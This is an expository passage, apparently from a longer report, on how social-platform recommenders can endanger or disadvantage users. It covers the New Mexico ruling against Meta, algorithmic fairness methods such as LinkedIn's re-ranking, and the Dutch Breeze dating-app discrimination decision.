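The judge gave two reasons. First, the state's requests were "vague and aspirational", which would have made it hard to tell whether Meta had complied, and they would have interfered too much with the business. Second, they would have changed how the platforms display content, which would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. Section 230 didn't save Meta from liability, but it helped Meta avoid a court order to change its algorithm.

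The ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults does change what the algorithms may produce. Unlike the rejected requests, it prohibits a specific result. An outsider can check whether a child's account appeared in an adult's suggestions, but it is much harder to check whether a ranking formula gives "enough" weight to safety.

The judge rejected New Mexico's request for an independent child safety monitor on similar grounds. The judge said that a monitor at a polluting factory measures known pollutants against fixed limits, whereas this monitor would have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and perhaps told the factory what to make. Instead, Meta must report on its compliance twice a year, and the state can go back to court. The judge may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if it causes repeated disputes.

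### The national settlement and Ofcom's rules

Later in August, Meta settled a separate lawsuit with the attorneys general of nearly all the other states. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, deals mainly with compulsive use. Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, with almost a third conditional on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and paying too. The company also promises to keep its existing default settings for contact with strangers and to make it harder for "potentially suspicious adults" to find, follow or interact with teenagers.

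That promise is narrower than New Mexico's ban because it covers only adults whom Meta already suspects. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections New Mexico already* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the child advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that the settlement doesn't turn off by default the algorithms "that connect kids to predators". But the settlement does include the kind of outside check that the New Mexico judge refused. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to raise concerns with the states.

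Britain regulates friend suggestions under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published codes of practice in December 2024 that took effect the following March. Under these codes, services with a significant risk of grooming should, by default, leave children out of the connections they suggest to other users. They should also hide children's lists of connections and block direct messages to children from accounts they aren't connected to.

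| | New Mexico order | National settlement | Ofcom codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Meta, for accounts in New Mexico | Meta, in participating states and territories | Any service in the UK with a significant grooming risk |
| Suggesting children to strangers | Banned if the stranger is an adult | Harder for adults whom Meta suspects | Off by default |
| Who checks | The state and the court | An independent auditor | Ofcom |

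Ofcom's rule also covers Meta's competitors, which the New Mexico court couldn't regulate. The judge worried that heavy restrictions on Meta alone would drive teenagers to other platforms, and noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had acted through their parliaments. Ofcom's rule is less strict in other respects, because children can change the default settings after the service has explained the risks, and a company may use other protections if it can show that these meet its legal duties.

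Keeping children out of suggestions also makes it harder for classmates to find a teenager who has just moved to a new school. The New Mexico court acknowledged that social media helps members of marginalised groups who may have no safe community offline.

### Suggestions that reveal a secret

Some suggestions do harm before anyone makes contact. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the online magazine Fusion that Facebook had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another as friends. One of them, a snowboarder in his thirties, noticed that the site had begun suggesting elderly and infirm strangers, and guessed that they saw his psychiatrist too. The patients may have had the psychiatrist's number in their phones, which would have given Facebook a link between them, but the company didn't confirm the cause.

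In a 2017 Gizmodo article, Hill described a sex worker who kept separate phone numbers and email addresses for her work and private life. Facebook still suggested some of her clients to her private account. If it also suggested her account to them, they could learn her real name.

In a 2011 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged similar harm from Google Buzz, a social network that Google had added to its email service in 2010. Buzz automatically set users up to follow people they often emailed, and could make those lists public. The commission alleged that the exposed contacts included abusive former husbands, people under restraining orders and the clients of therapists. Google settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to 20 years of independent privacy audits.

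Hill's cases rest on what users noticed and on Facebook's limited explanations, and some of the suggestions could have had an innocent cause, such as a mutual friend. The cause is clearer in the Google case, because Google openly designed its system to turn email contacts into suggested connections.

### Accounts that encourage self-harm

A recommender can also lead people to accounts that present starvation or self-injury as admirable. Some use the label "thinspiration", so a system could easily treat them as role models for a user interested in dieting.

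In 2021 the office of US senator Richard Blumenthal opened an Instagram account as a 13-year-old girl and followed some accounts about dieting and eating disorders. Blumenthal told a Senate hearing that within a day, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury. The test shows how quickly recommendations could narrow after a few follows. But it used only one account, which started by following related content, so it can't show what a typical 13-year-old girl would have seen.

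At a 2022 inquest in London, the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and noted that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking for it. Most of the evidence, though, concerned posts rather than suggestions of accounts to follow.

In the New Mexico case, an expert for the state estimated that 40% of the state's middle-school pupils with disordered eating would not have had it without social media. The expert used survey data and adjusted for the other factors that the survey recorded. Meta's experts disputed that research had established such effects, but the judge found the state's analysis more thorough. The estimate covers every platform and every kind of use, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recommended accounts.

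### Why engagement scores miss danger

A groomer, a psychiatric patient and a girl with an eating disorder have little in common, but the same weakness in a recommender can harm all of them. The score predicts whether people will respond to a suggestion, and contains nothing about whether contact is wanted or safe. A simplified friend recommender might use

score = chance that the user sends a request × chance that the other person accepts

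Suppose a man has recently added several teenagers. The system estimates a 50% chance that he would send a request to a 14-year-old girl and a 30% chance that she would accept, which gives a score of 0.15. For a former colleague, the chances are 20% and 60%, which gives 0.12. The system therefore shows him the girl. If she accepts, the log records a success, and similar girls move up his list.

A company could subtract a penalty for danger:

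safer score = score − w × chance of serious harm

If the chance of harm is 1% for the girl and zero for the colleague, the colleague comes first only when w is above 3, meaning the company is willing to give up more than three accepted requests to prevent one case of serious harm. Most people would set w far higher, but someone has to choose it, and a system that only maximises engagement in effect sets it at zero.

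Estimating the chance of harm is also difficult. Clicks and acceptances arrive within seconds and in huge numbers, while reports of abuse come late or not at all, because many victims are afraid or ashamed. A child's acceptance of a request is poor evidence of safety when the sender is hiding his intentions.

Even good data on abuse wouldn't protect the psychiatrist's patients. They were harmed by seeing the suggestion, and the prediction behind it was correct, since they did have someone in common. A more accurate recommender could expose more secrets of this kind.

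### How often it happens

None of the large numbers in court records measures how often suggestions lead to abuse. One expert estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. That figure includes every kind of technology and doesn't separate abusers who found a child through a suggestion from those who already knew the child. A state investigator testified that his unit receives dozens of reports a month about the sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram, but these also don't show how the victims and offenders met.

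Counts of reports can understate or overstate the harm. Many victims never come forward, but the head of the same unit testified that most of the reports Meta sends are "junk tips" that police can't act on.

Lawsuits and news stories begin with people who were harmed, so they leave out the suggestions that ended well or that users ignored. Case records would look much the same if the true rate of harm were ten times higher or lower. To calculate that rate, researchers would need both the total number of suggestions and the number that led to harm. If a platform made a billion suggestions a day and one in a million led to serious harm, there would be 1,000 harmful suggestions a day, although almost every user would find the feature harmless.

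The internal figures of 26% and 80% date from 2019 and 2020. The judge found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, so the figures describe systems that Meta has since changed. The judgment gives no newer figures.

The orders may not produce such figures either. Meta must tell the court how it is complying and report how well it detects new images of child sexual abuse. In the national settlement, it also agrees to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. Those evaluations could show whether dangerous contact is becoming rarer, but measuring how much of it starts with a suggestion would require a record of how each contact began.

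## Which design changes have been tested and what they did

Designers can try to make matching fairer by correcting the data a recommender learns from, adjusting its scores, reordering its lists, or changing what users can see and choose. Chatbot users have fewer options. They can ask for a balanced list, but in tests, asking for one also led to more invented names.

### Correcting the training data

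A log of past recommendations contains a lot about popular people and little about anyone else. Kawamura and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the pairs that the system rarely showed. They estimate the chance that the system showed each pair, and then calculate

weight of a pair = 1 / (chance that the system showed it)

training error = Σ (weight × error) / Σ weight

Suppose a mentoring site has 100 possible pairs involving a famous mentor and 100 involving a new one. It shows half of the famous mentor's pairs and 2% of the new mentor's, so its log holds 50 outcomes for the famous mentor and two for the new one. If each of the famous mentor's outcomes gets a weight of 2 and each of the new mentor's gets a weight of 50, both mentors count equally in training. This method is called counterfactual because it estimates what the system would have learned if the site had shown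 every pair.

The drawback is that two students' answers now stand for 100. If both were in a hurry, the system would estimate that nobody wants the new mentor. Kawamura and colleagues limited this problem by capping the weights at 50 and dividing by their sum. They compared the result with a standard reciprocal recommender that ignores who was shown to whom.

| Data | Users who appear in at least one top-ten list | Gini coefficient of exposure |
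|---|---|---|
| Artificial market | Rose from 50% to 76% | Fell from 0.708 to 0.535 |
| Computer scientists who wrote papers together | Rose from 42% to 45% | Fell from 0.688 to 0.686 |
| Users of a review site who trusted each other | Rose from 43% to 45% | Fell from 0.695 to 0.679 |

Accuracy also improved slightly on all three datasets, but the large gain in fairness appeared only in the artificial market. The researchers had created the bias in that market with a rule based on popularity, which made it fairly easy to estimate who had been shown. The other two datasets record who worked with or trusted whom, but not who saw whose profile, so the method had to infer exposure from users' activity.

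A dating app has better records of whom it showed, so it might see larger gains. But weighting can't help with pairs the system never showed, because the log has no outcomes for them. Kawamura and colleagues suggest choosing a small share of suggestions at random from pairs that could plausibly match.

### Adjusting the scores at LinkedIn

LinkedIn tested a correction to its connection recommender on live traffic. The company was concerned that a feedback loop could rank members who seldom use the site lower in its lists. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe the correction, which adjusts the model's scores after it produces them, without changing the model itself.

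The system records the scores of members in each group who received an invitation after being recommended. It then replaces each candidate's score with a percentile, the share of those invited members in the candidate's own group who scored lower. If the median score among invited members is 0.20 for infrequent users and 0.40 for frequent users, an infrequent user with a score of 0.20 and a frequent user with a score of 0.40 both get a new score of 0.50 and rank equally.

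The system also has to allow for position in the list. If a profile at rank 5 attracts 40% of the invitations it would attract at rank 1, each invitation from rank 5 counts 2.5 times in the calculation. Finally, the company chooses how far to go:

final score = α × adjusted score + (1 − α) × original score

LinkedIn set α at 0.99, almost the full correction. Infrequent members received 5.7% more invitations and accepted 4.9% more. With a stricter version, which also equalised the scores of people who didn't receive invitations, the increases were only 2.8% and 2.3%.

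Neither version had a statistically significant effect on frequent members. Nandy and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations improved overall, but the test could have missed a small loss. If infrequent members received a tenth of all invitations, and their 5.7% gain came entirely at the expense of frequent members, frequent members would lose only about 0.6% of their invitations, which would be hard to detect.

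A correction like this can improve a recommender when the original scores are wrong. In a simulation by the same researchers, positive responses became more common as α rose, because the researchers had built the simulated scores to overrate one group and the correction removed that error. If the scores were accurate, the same correction would promote people whom users want less.

The live test compared members by how often they used the site. It doesn't show what the correction would do for women or ethnic minorities, though the method works the same way for any group the company can identify.

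### Re-ranking a finished list

Re-ranking is the simplest remedy to add to an existing system, since it needs only the finished list, each person's group and a target share for each group. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, set out the algorithm that LinkedIn chose for its recruiters' search tool. It fills the list from the top, and at each rank k it does the following:

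1. Multiply k by each group's target share. Rounding the result down gives the fewest members the group should have in the first k places, and rounding it up gives the most.
2. If any group is below its minimum, take the highest-scoring person left in the groups that are below theirs.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring person left in any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose the mentoring site from the chapter on measurement sets a target of 30% for the minority, whose three mentors stood at ranks 8, 9 and 10. The algorithm produces this list:

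| New rank | Fewest minority mentors so far | Most minority mentors so far | Mentor chosen | Relevance score | Old rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Majority | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Majority | 0.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Majority | 0.85 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Minority | 0.50 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Majority | 0.80 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Majority | 0.75 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Minority | 0.46 | 9 |
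| 8 | 2 | 3 | Majority | 0.70 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | Majority | 0.65 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Minority | 0.43 | 10 |

The minority mentors move to ranks 4, 7 and 10, which raises their average expected requests from 140 to 164 and lowers the majority mentors' average from 435 to 419. Total requests fall by only 1%, because the top three mentors, who attract the most attention, stay the same.

The minority's share of exposure rises only from 20% to 23%, well short of 30%, because rounding down lets the algorithm wait until rank 4 before it includes anyone from the minority. A company that wants equal exposure would need a stricter rule. But a company that thinks exposure should follow relevance would object to the new list, because the minority now gets 22% more exposure per unit of relevance than the majority.

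LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018, giving reordered results to a random half of its hundreds of thousands of recruiter accounts. The target for each search was the gender balance among all members who met the recruiter's criteria. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number that received a positive answer changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the algorithm for all recruiters.

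This is strong evidence that a company can change who appears in its lists without putting off its customers, but much weaker evidence that the change benefits women. Geyik and colleagues report total messages, not messages to women, and recruiters could have scrolled past the candidates who moved up. The target is also based only on candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. If a search requires ten years of unbroken experience, women who took time off to raise children are excluded before the algorithm counts anyone.

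Geyik and colleagues prove that the method always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more because several groups may need the same place in the list at once. A company that combines gender with age bands can easily have four or more groups. The researchers also offer a slower alternative that plans several places ahead and always meets the minimums, though its lists scored somewhat lower in simulations.

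Pinterest, where users collect pictures for ideas about clothes or make-up, has widened the range of skin tones it shows in search results, related products and the first page that new users see (*Representation Online Matters*, 2023). It uses software that detects the skin tone visible in an image. When ranking results, the system balances variety of skin tone against usefulness. It can also account for other kinds of variety, such as the user's different interests.

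Seeing people with similar skin tones may matter a great deal to someone looking for a hairstyle or a role model. But the system classifies the picture, not the person who posted it. A brand with no dark-skinned staff can post photos of dark-skinned models, so more varied pictures wouldn't show that dark-skinned creators had gained followers.

### Sharing matches fairly between two sides

LinkedIn's algorithm re-ranks one list at a time. For dating apps, where both sides must agree, Tomita and Yokoyama consider all the lists together and use expected matches.

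Their method borrows a formula from economics called Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. On an app that matches men with women, it holds the men's lists fixed and chooses the women's lists that maximise

U(1) × U(2) × … × U(n)

where U(i) is the number of matches that man i can expect. It then holds the women's lists fixed and chooses the men's lists that maximise the same product for the women. It repeats the two steps until the lists stop changing.

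Multiplication protects people who have little. Suppose an app with two men is choosing between two sets of lists:

| | Adam's expected matches | Bilal's expected matches | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that favour Adam | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| More equal lists | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.75 |

An app that maximises the total picks the first row, while one that maximises the product picks the second. In the first row, an extra tenth of a match would raise the product by 20% if it went to Bilal but by only 2.5% if it went to Adam. The product is zero if anyone has no chance of a match, so maximising it gives everyone some chance where possible.

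Like the envy test, choosing by the product gives the same result even if everyone shares a prejudice. If every woman's predicted interest in Bilal fell by half, the product would halve in both rows, so the method would still choose the second. An app that maximised the total would have even more reason to favour Adam.

Tomita and Yokoyama prove that if users look only at the first profile in their lists, lists that maximise both products leave nobody envious. For the men, maximising the product gives the same result as a market in which each man gets the same amount of play money to bid for first places in the women's lists. Each man could have bought the places that any other man bought, so he has no reason to prefer them to his own.

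If users look further down the list, the proof requires each user to have several others on the same side with almost the same chances of matching with each potential partner. Envy then has an upper limit, which falls as the users in such a group become more alike. The requirement is plausible on an app with millions of members, but less so in a small town or a specialised mentoring scheme.

The researchers compared their method with one designed to produce the most matches. They tested both on artificial markets with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, and on the estimated preferences of 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform. The table shows results when attention declines gradually down the list. A pair counts as envious if one person would prefer the other's places on the lists.

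| Market | Expected matches when maximising matches | Expected matches with the Nash method | Loss | Change in envious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with purely personal tastes | 136.4 | 136.0 | 0.3% | From 21 to almost none |
| Artificial, with general popularity making up 80% of each person's interest | 90.5 | 79.6 | 12% | From about 2,460 to 2 |
| Japanese dating platform | 111.4 | 90.4 | 19% | From 765 to 45 |

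Fairness hardly reduces the number of matches when people want different partners, but reduces it much more when they compete for the same few. On the Japanese data, the fair method produces 19% fewer matches than the best method and 15% fewer than ranking people by predicted mutual interest. An app that ranked people only by how much the user would like them would produce just 60 matches.

Tomita and Yokoyama also tested formulas between the total and the product, using a faster, approximate version of their algorithm. On the Japanese data, one of these compromises produced 85% fewer envious pairs than the fast match-maximising version, and lost only 1.4% of expected matches. A dating company worried about its revenue would probably accept this much more readily than a 19% loss.

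These figures all come from predicted preferences, and the researchers have not tested the method on live users. The exact version took over 1,000 seconds when the larger side of the market had 50 to 75 people. The fast version took about 200 seconds for 200 to 300 people, which is still far fewer than a large app has.

The method may also give men lists that are not the best ones for them, because it chooses each man's list to improve the women's chances. This loss is harder to see in the totals, but Tomita argues that users notice this kind of loss most, because they can see their own lists but not the lists in which they appear. Under Tomita's later method for crowded markets, only about 10% of users in artificial markets could have gained from a different list. Tomita did not compare that method with the Nash method, so the size of the loss remains unknown.

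The Nash method also takes predicted preferences as given. If an app has wrongly learned from a biased log that few women like Bilal's photos, the method will share out matches fairly according to that mistaken prediction. The counterfactual method addresses bias earlier, when preferences are predicted, so a platform could use both. Kawamura and colleagues expect fairness rules to result in fewer lost matches when the scores are less biased, but they did not test the combination.

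### Why fair lists can still lead to unequal networks

In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) simulated how a network would look after years of corrected recommendations, which a test lasting a few weeks can't show. The network had 1,000 people, 65% of them in a majority group whose members started with 30% more connections on average. The recommender ran for 2,500 steps and showed people lists of 20 names.

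Without any correction, the majority's lead doubled to 60%. The researchers then tried two fairness rules. One required each list to give both groups the same average exposure, and the other required each list to give them the same average number of expected connections. Both rules worked as designed. The first cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. Under the second, the majority made up 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by being recommended.

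The gap in average connections still grew under both rules, though more slowly. By the end, the average minority member had 2.1 more connections under the exposure rule than with no rule, and 2.6 more under the other rule.

The rules failed because they control who appears in the lists but not who reads them. In the simulation, people with more connections see suggestions more often and are more likely to act on them. Suppose 650 majority members have an average of 13 connections and 350 minority members have an average of 10. Under a fairness rule, the site then creates 1,000 new connections in which 650 of the people chosen from the lists belong to the majority and 350 to the minority. But 800 of the people choosing them belong to the majority, because majority members visit more often.

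Each new connection counts for both people, so the majority gains 1,450 connections and the minority gains 550. That is an average of 2.2 for each majority member and 1.6 for each minority member. Although every list was fair, the gap in average connections per person widens from 3.0 to about 3.7.

Equal exposure can leave a minority with less than its share of connections even when both groups are equally active. Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which every newcomer makes exactly one connection. Suppose the minority makes up 35% of the population, and newcomers accept 70% of suggested people from their own group and 30% from the other. If an equal-exposure rule sets the minority's share of suggestions at 35%, then 19% of majority newcomers and 56% of minority newcomers connect with a minority member. In the long run the minority holds 33.3% of all connections,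 counting both people in each, compared with 32.2% without the rule. The rule therefore closes less than half of the gap to 35%.

One remedy is to adjust the lists as the network changes. In this model, Akpinar and colleagues have the system discard some suggestions before showing them, at rates that depend on the groups of the two people involved and on the minority's current share of connections. They prove that this share then settles at 35%.

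In this example, their version must fill 56% of majority newcomers' suggestions with minority members, but only 19% of minority newcomers' suggestions, to make every newcomer connect with a minority member 35% of the time. As a result, a woman in engineering would see fewer women and might miss the kind of mentor who helped students in Massachusetts. The site could reach the same overall share by keeping minority members at 35% of minority newcomers' suggestions and raising their share of majority newcomers' suggestions to about 42%.

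Neither version deals with members who rarely visit. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that platforms also need measures aimed at the people who receive suggestions, but did not test any. A site could, for example, email suggestions to members who seldom log in.

This problem may affect LinkedIn's correction for infrequent members, who by definition see fewer suggestions. The live test counted the invitations they received, and more invitations might encourage some of them to return. But if they don't start sending invitations themselves, the gap between them and frequent members will keep growing.

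The simulation's results depend on the assumption that well-connected people remain the most active. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a very large network may stop looking for contacts and wait for invitations, which would slow the growth of the gap. They also warn that extra exposure could harm a group if users discriminate against it.

Closing the gap between group averages would still leave most people in much the same position. Under the exposure rule, minority members gained 2.1 connections on average but the median rose by only one, so the largest gains went to a few well-connected members, as in the simulation by Fabbri and colleagues.

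### Removing race filters from dating apps

All these methods work out of users' sight, but some researchers would also change the interface. In *Debiasing Desire* (2018), Hutson, Taft and colleagues examined 25 top-grossing dating apps and found that 17 let users filter people by ethnicity. They argue that these filters shape preferences as well as record them, because listing ethnicity next to age and distance suggests that it is a normal way to choose a partner, and because users who filter this way never see people who might have changed their minds.

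Some evidence suggests that contact can change behaviour. Kevin Lewis studied messages on the American dating site OkCupid in 2013 and found that people who replied to someone of another race later started more interracial exchanges than they otherwise would have. The effect was short-lived, and people who reply may already be more open to such exchanges than those who don't. Users who set a filter to exclude a group are probably the least likely to change their behaviour this way.

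The main objection to removing ethnicity filters is that minority users rely on them too. If a minority makes up 5% of an app's members and the app shows 20 profiles a day, a minority member who wants a partner from the same background will see about one such profile a day without a filter, and up to 20 with one. Some people want a partner who shares their language or religion, or who has faced the same racism. Others use filters to avoid people who treat their ethnicity as a fetish. Grindr, an app used mainly by gay men, removed its ethnicity filter in 2020, while Hinge kept its ethnicity preference and defended it on behalf of minority members.

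Removing the filter could also shift the discrimination into the ranking. Suppose 30% of majority members use the filter to exclude minority profiles, and the other 70% like one in ten of those they see. With the filter, minority profiles get ten likes for every 100 views. Without it, the 30% also see these profiles but never like them, so the rate falls to seven. A recommender that learns from likes would then treat minority profiles as less attractive and might show them less often to everyone, including people who would have liked them.

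An app that drops the filter should therefore check how its ranking changes, and may need one of the corrections already described. It could instead replace the filter with a weaker preference that moves profiles up or down without hiding anyone, or let users ask to see more of a group but not exclude one. Asking to see more of a group would help the minority member in the example, but a majority member could use it to fill a list with other majority members, which has nearly the same effect as excluding the minority.

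Letting only minority members use the filter would avoid that problem, but the app would have to record everyone's ethnicity and treat people differently because of it. Before choosing, a company could remove the filter in a random selection of cities and compare minority members' matches, reports of racist messages and departures from the app with those in other cities. Measuring only how often users see people of other ethnicities would not be enough, because removing the filter would almost always increase that number.

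## What discrimination law and audits can establish

Discrimination law can apply to an algorithm that has no information about anyone's ethnicity. For example, the Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its recommender showed dark-skinned members less often, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's non-discrimination authority, what the law required. The Institute's answer in September 2023 was one of the first decisions in Europe to apply discrimination law to a digital system.

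### Why Breeze suspected its algorithm

Breeze had about 30,000 active users a month. It shows each member only a handful of profiles a day and has no chat function. Two members who like each other go straight to arranging a date, for which Breeze charges them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the limit on profiles makes the algorithm unusually important. On many other apps, members can keep rejecting suggestions until someone suitable appears, but Breeze members soon run out.

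Breeze didn't ask members about their ethnicity or let them filter by it. Its algorithm had no access to photos and predicted the chance of a match from profile texts and past likes. Even so, some members said in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. According to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, the company's data analyst Thomas Crul also came to suspect that the algorithm was reinforcing human prejudices.

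Breeze reasoned that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, and most of its members were light-skinned. Dark-skinned members would therefore have a lower predicted chance of matching with most other members. Since the algorithm favoured pairs with a high predicted chance, it would show dark-skinned members less often. Breeze couldn't confirm this by inspecting the algorithm, because it didn't know exactly how the software calculated the chances.

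### What the Institute decided

The Institute first had to decide whether the Dutch Equal Treatment Act applied to Breeze. The Act prohibits companies from discriminating when they offer goods or services. Its members may choose their dates on any grounds, including ethnicity, but Breeze actively helps decide who meets whom and earns money from it, so the Institute found that Breeze provides a service. It also found that when a service works much worse for one group, that group has less access to it.

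Under the Act, direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by refusing to show dark-skinned members at all. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that particularly disadvantages people with that attribute. Neither requires an intention to discriminate. A company can defend indirect discrimination with an objective justification, but the law allows only a few specific exceptions for direct discrimination.

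The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm didn't use ethnicity, skin colour or photos. This is the usual view, but *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report that the Institute commissioned, mentions recent arguments by legal scholars that using a substitute for a protected attribute can sometimes be direct discrimination too. If Breeze's algorithm had learned from members' likes to sort people into groups that closely matched their ethnicity, whether the company was allowed to justify the result could have depended on whether this counted as direct discrimination.

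The Institute found indirect discrimination. It accepted Breeze's account of how the algorithm worked and concluded that the app showed dark-skinned members less often.

Breeze had asked whether it was allowed to adjust the algorithm to promote diversity. The Institute replied that Breeze had to correct the discriminatory effect, because the company had offered no justification for it. Breeze had also asked how far it could go in raising dark-skinned members' chances of a match. The Institute answered that preventing discrimination isn't positive discrimination, because it gives these members a more equal position, not a privileged one.

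The decision resembles a court judgment but is only advisory. It also leaves the target unclear, because the Institute said that Breeze may not amplify its members' preferences but did not say whether the app may reproduce them. Suppose members like dark-skinned profiles 80% as often as light-skinned ones, and Breeze shows dark-skinned members 70 times for every 100 times it shows light-skinned members. Breeze would have to raise the 70 to 80 if it may reproduce preferences, or to 100 if it must give both groups equal exposure.

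### Correction or preferential treatment

Whether adjusting recommendations counts as positive discrimination matters to any company that does it, because European courts have been strict about preferential treatment. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, most of which concern jobs. In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose a man if there were reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed the appointment of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

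Many fairness methods look like the policies that the Court rejected. LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, applied to the mentoring site, moved a minority mentor with a relevance score of 0.50 above a majority mentor with a score of 0.80. A court that treated the score as a measure of merit and the method as a quota might well object.

Weerts and colleagues reply that this comparison wrongly assumes the original scores are neutral. If a system scores minority mentors too low because past users were prejudiced, correcting the scores prevents discrimination and doesn't favour anyone. They see the Breeze decision as an example of this.

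The argument works best when a company can show that its scores are wrong. It is harder to apply when the scores accurately predict what prejudiced users will do. Weerts describes the boundary between preventing discrimination and preferential treatment as a complicated question of values when the cause is existing social inequality. The Institute didn't have to settle that question, because it took Breeze's second question to be about measures that prevent a disadvantage. A company that showed dark-skinned members more often than light-skinned ones couldn't safely rely on the decision.

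### What the Institute did not examine

Breeze produced no statistics on how often it showed members of each group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that feedback from some users and a plausible theory don't establish that dark-skinned members were at a disadvantage in the legal sense. American and European research does support the assumption that many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity. But neither Breeze nor the Institute measured how strongly the algorithm favoured members with a high chance of matching, so the size of any effect is unknown.

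The Institute also didn't consider whether Breeze could have justified the effect. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius work through the three conditions that a justification has to meet:

- The company must have a legitimate aim. A purely economic aim isn't enough, but helping people find suitable partners probably is.
- The algorithm must be an appropriate way to achieve the aim. Breeze would have to show that it produces more matches than, say, random suggestions.
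- The algorithm must be necessary. Breeze would have to show that no reasonable alternative would do less harm, and that the harm is proportionate to the benefit.

Breeze would find necessity the hardest to prove. According to Weerts, an alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. In Tomita and Yokoyama's tests on Japanese data, one compromise method greatly reduced envy between members and lost only 1.4% of expected matches, while their strictest method lost 19%. If Breeze could close most of its ethnic gap by losing 1.4% of expected matches, it would struggle to defend its existing algorithm. If it had to lose 19%, whether the alternative was reasonable would be much more debatable.

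De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that Breeze may never have discriminated illegally. That conclusion doesn't make the Institute's advice wrong, because Breeze asked whether it could fix a suspected problem, and few companies would ask if they first had to prove that they had discriminated. But the decision is weak evidence that the algorithm treated dark-skinned members unfairly.

Two other cases before the Institute show how much depends on who has to produce the evidence.

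| Case | Evidence of a disadvantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breeze, 2023 | The company's own suspicions and users' comments | Indirect discrimination, with no ruling on justification |
| Free University Amsterdam, 2022–2023 | A dark-skinned student's trouble with exam software that uses face detection | Presumption of discrimination, which the university later rebutted |
| Meta, 2025 | Outside research on who saw job advertisements on Facebook | Unlawful indirect discrimination |

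In the university case, the student's account was enough for an interim ruling that gave the university ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. She didn't have to prove how the software worked. The university then proved that the software had not disadvantaged her more than light-skinned students.

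The evidence against Meta was stronger than the evidence against Breeze. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that the campaign group Global Witness found that 79% of the people who saw an advertisement for pre-school jobs were women. Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mainly to men, so a surplus of women among its users in the area can't explain both results. The Institute told Meta to revise its algorithm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

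### What an audit of Breeze would need

An audit that compares groups must specify an outcome, a protected attribute, a reference population and a threshold for action. Weerts sets out these choices for algorithms that select people, such as those that sort CVs, but they apply equally to a dating app.

For Breeze, the obvious outcome to measure is how often the app shows each member. An auditor needs logs of who appeared in whose suggestions and a list of everyone who could have appeared, because members the app never shows are missing from the logs.

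The reference population must consist of people in a comparable situation. A fair comparison might include only active members of the same sex and similar age who live in the same area. If dark-skinned members are concentrated in cities where everyone gets more views, comparing them with light-skinned members across the whole country could hide a disadvantage within each city. Adjusting for activity is riskier, because people the app rarely shows may become inactive as a result.

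Each adjustment leaves fewer people to compare. Suppose a tenth of Breeze's 30,000 members are dark-skinned. Splitting those 3,000 people by two sexes, three age groups and five cities leaves an average of only 100 in each group.

The number of people determines how small a gap an audit can detect. If the standard deviation of members' exposure is about as large as the average, a gap has to exceed roughly

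1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

of average exposure to pass the usual test of statistical significance, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups.

| Dark-skinned members in the audit | Light-skinned members in the audit | Smallest gap that would be statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 27,000 | 4% |
| 300 | 2,700 | 12% |
| 30 | 270 | 38% |

If a mentoring scheme with 300 members showed minority mentors a third less often than others, an audit might be unable to rule out chance. Counting every view as a separate case wouldn't solve this, because 1,000 views of the same popular mentor provide little evidence about how the site treats other mentors.

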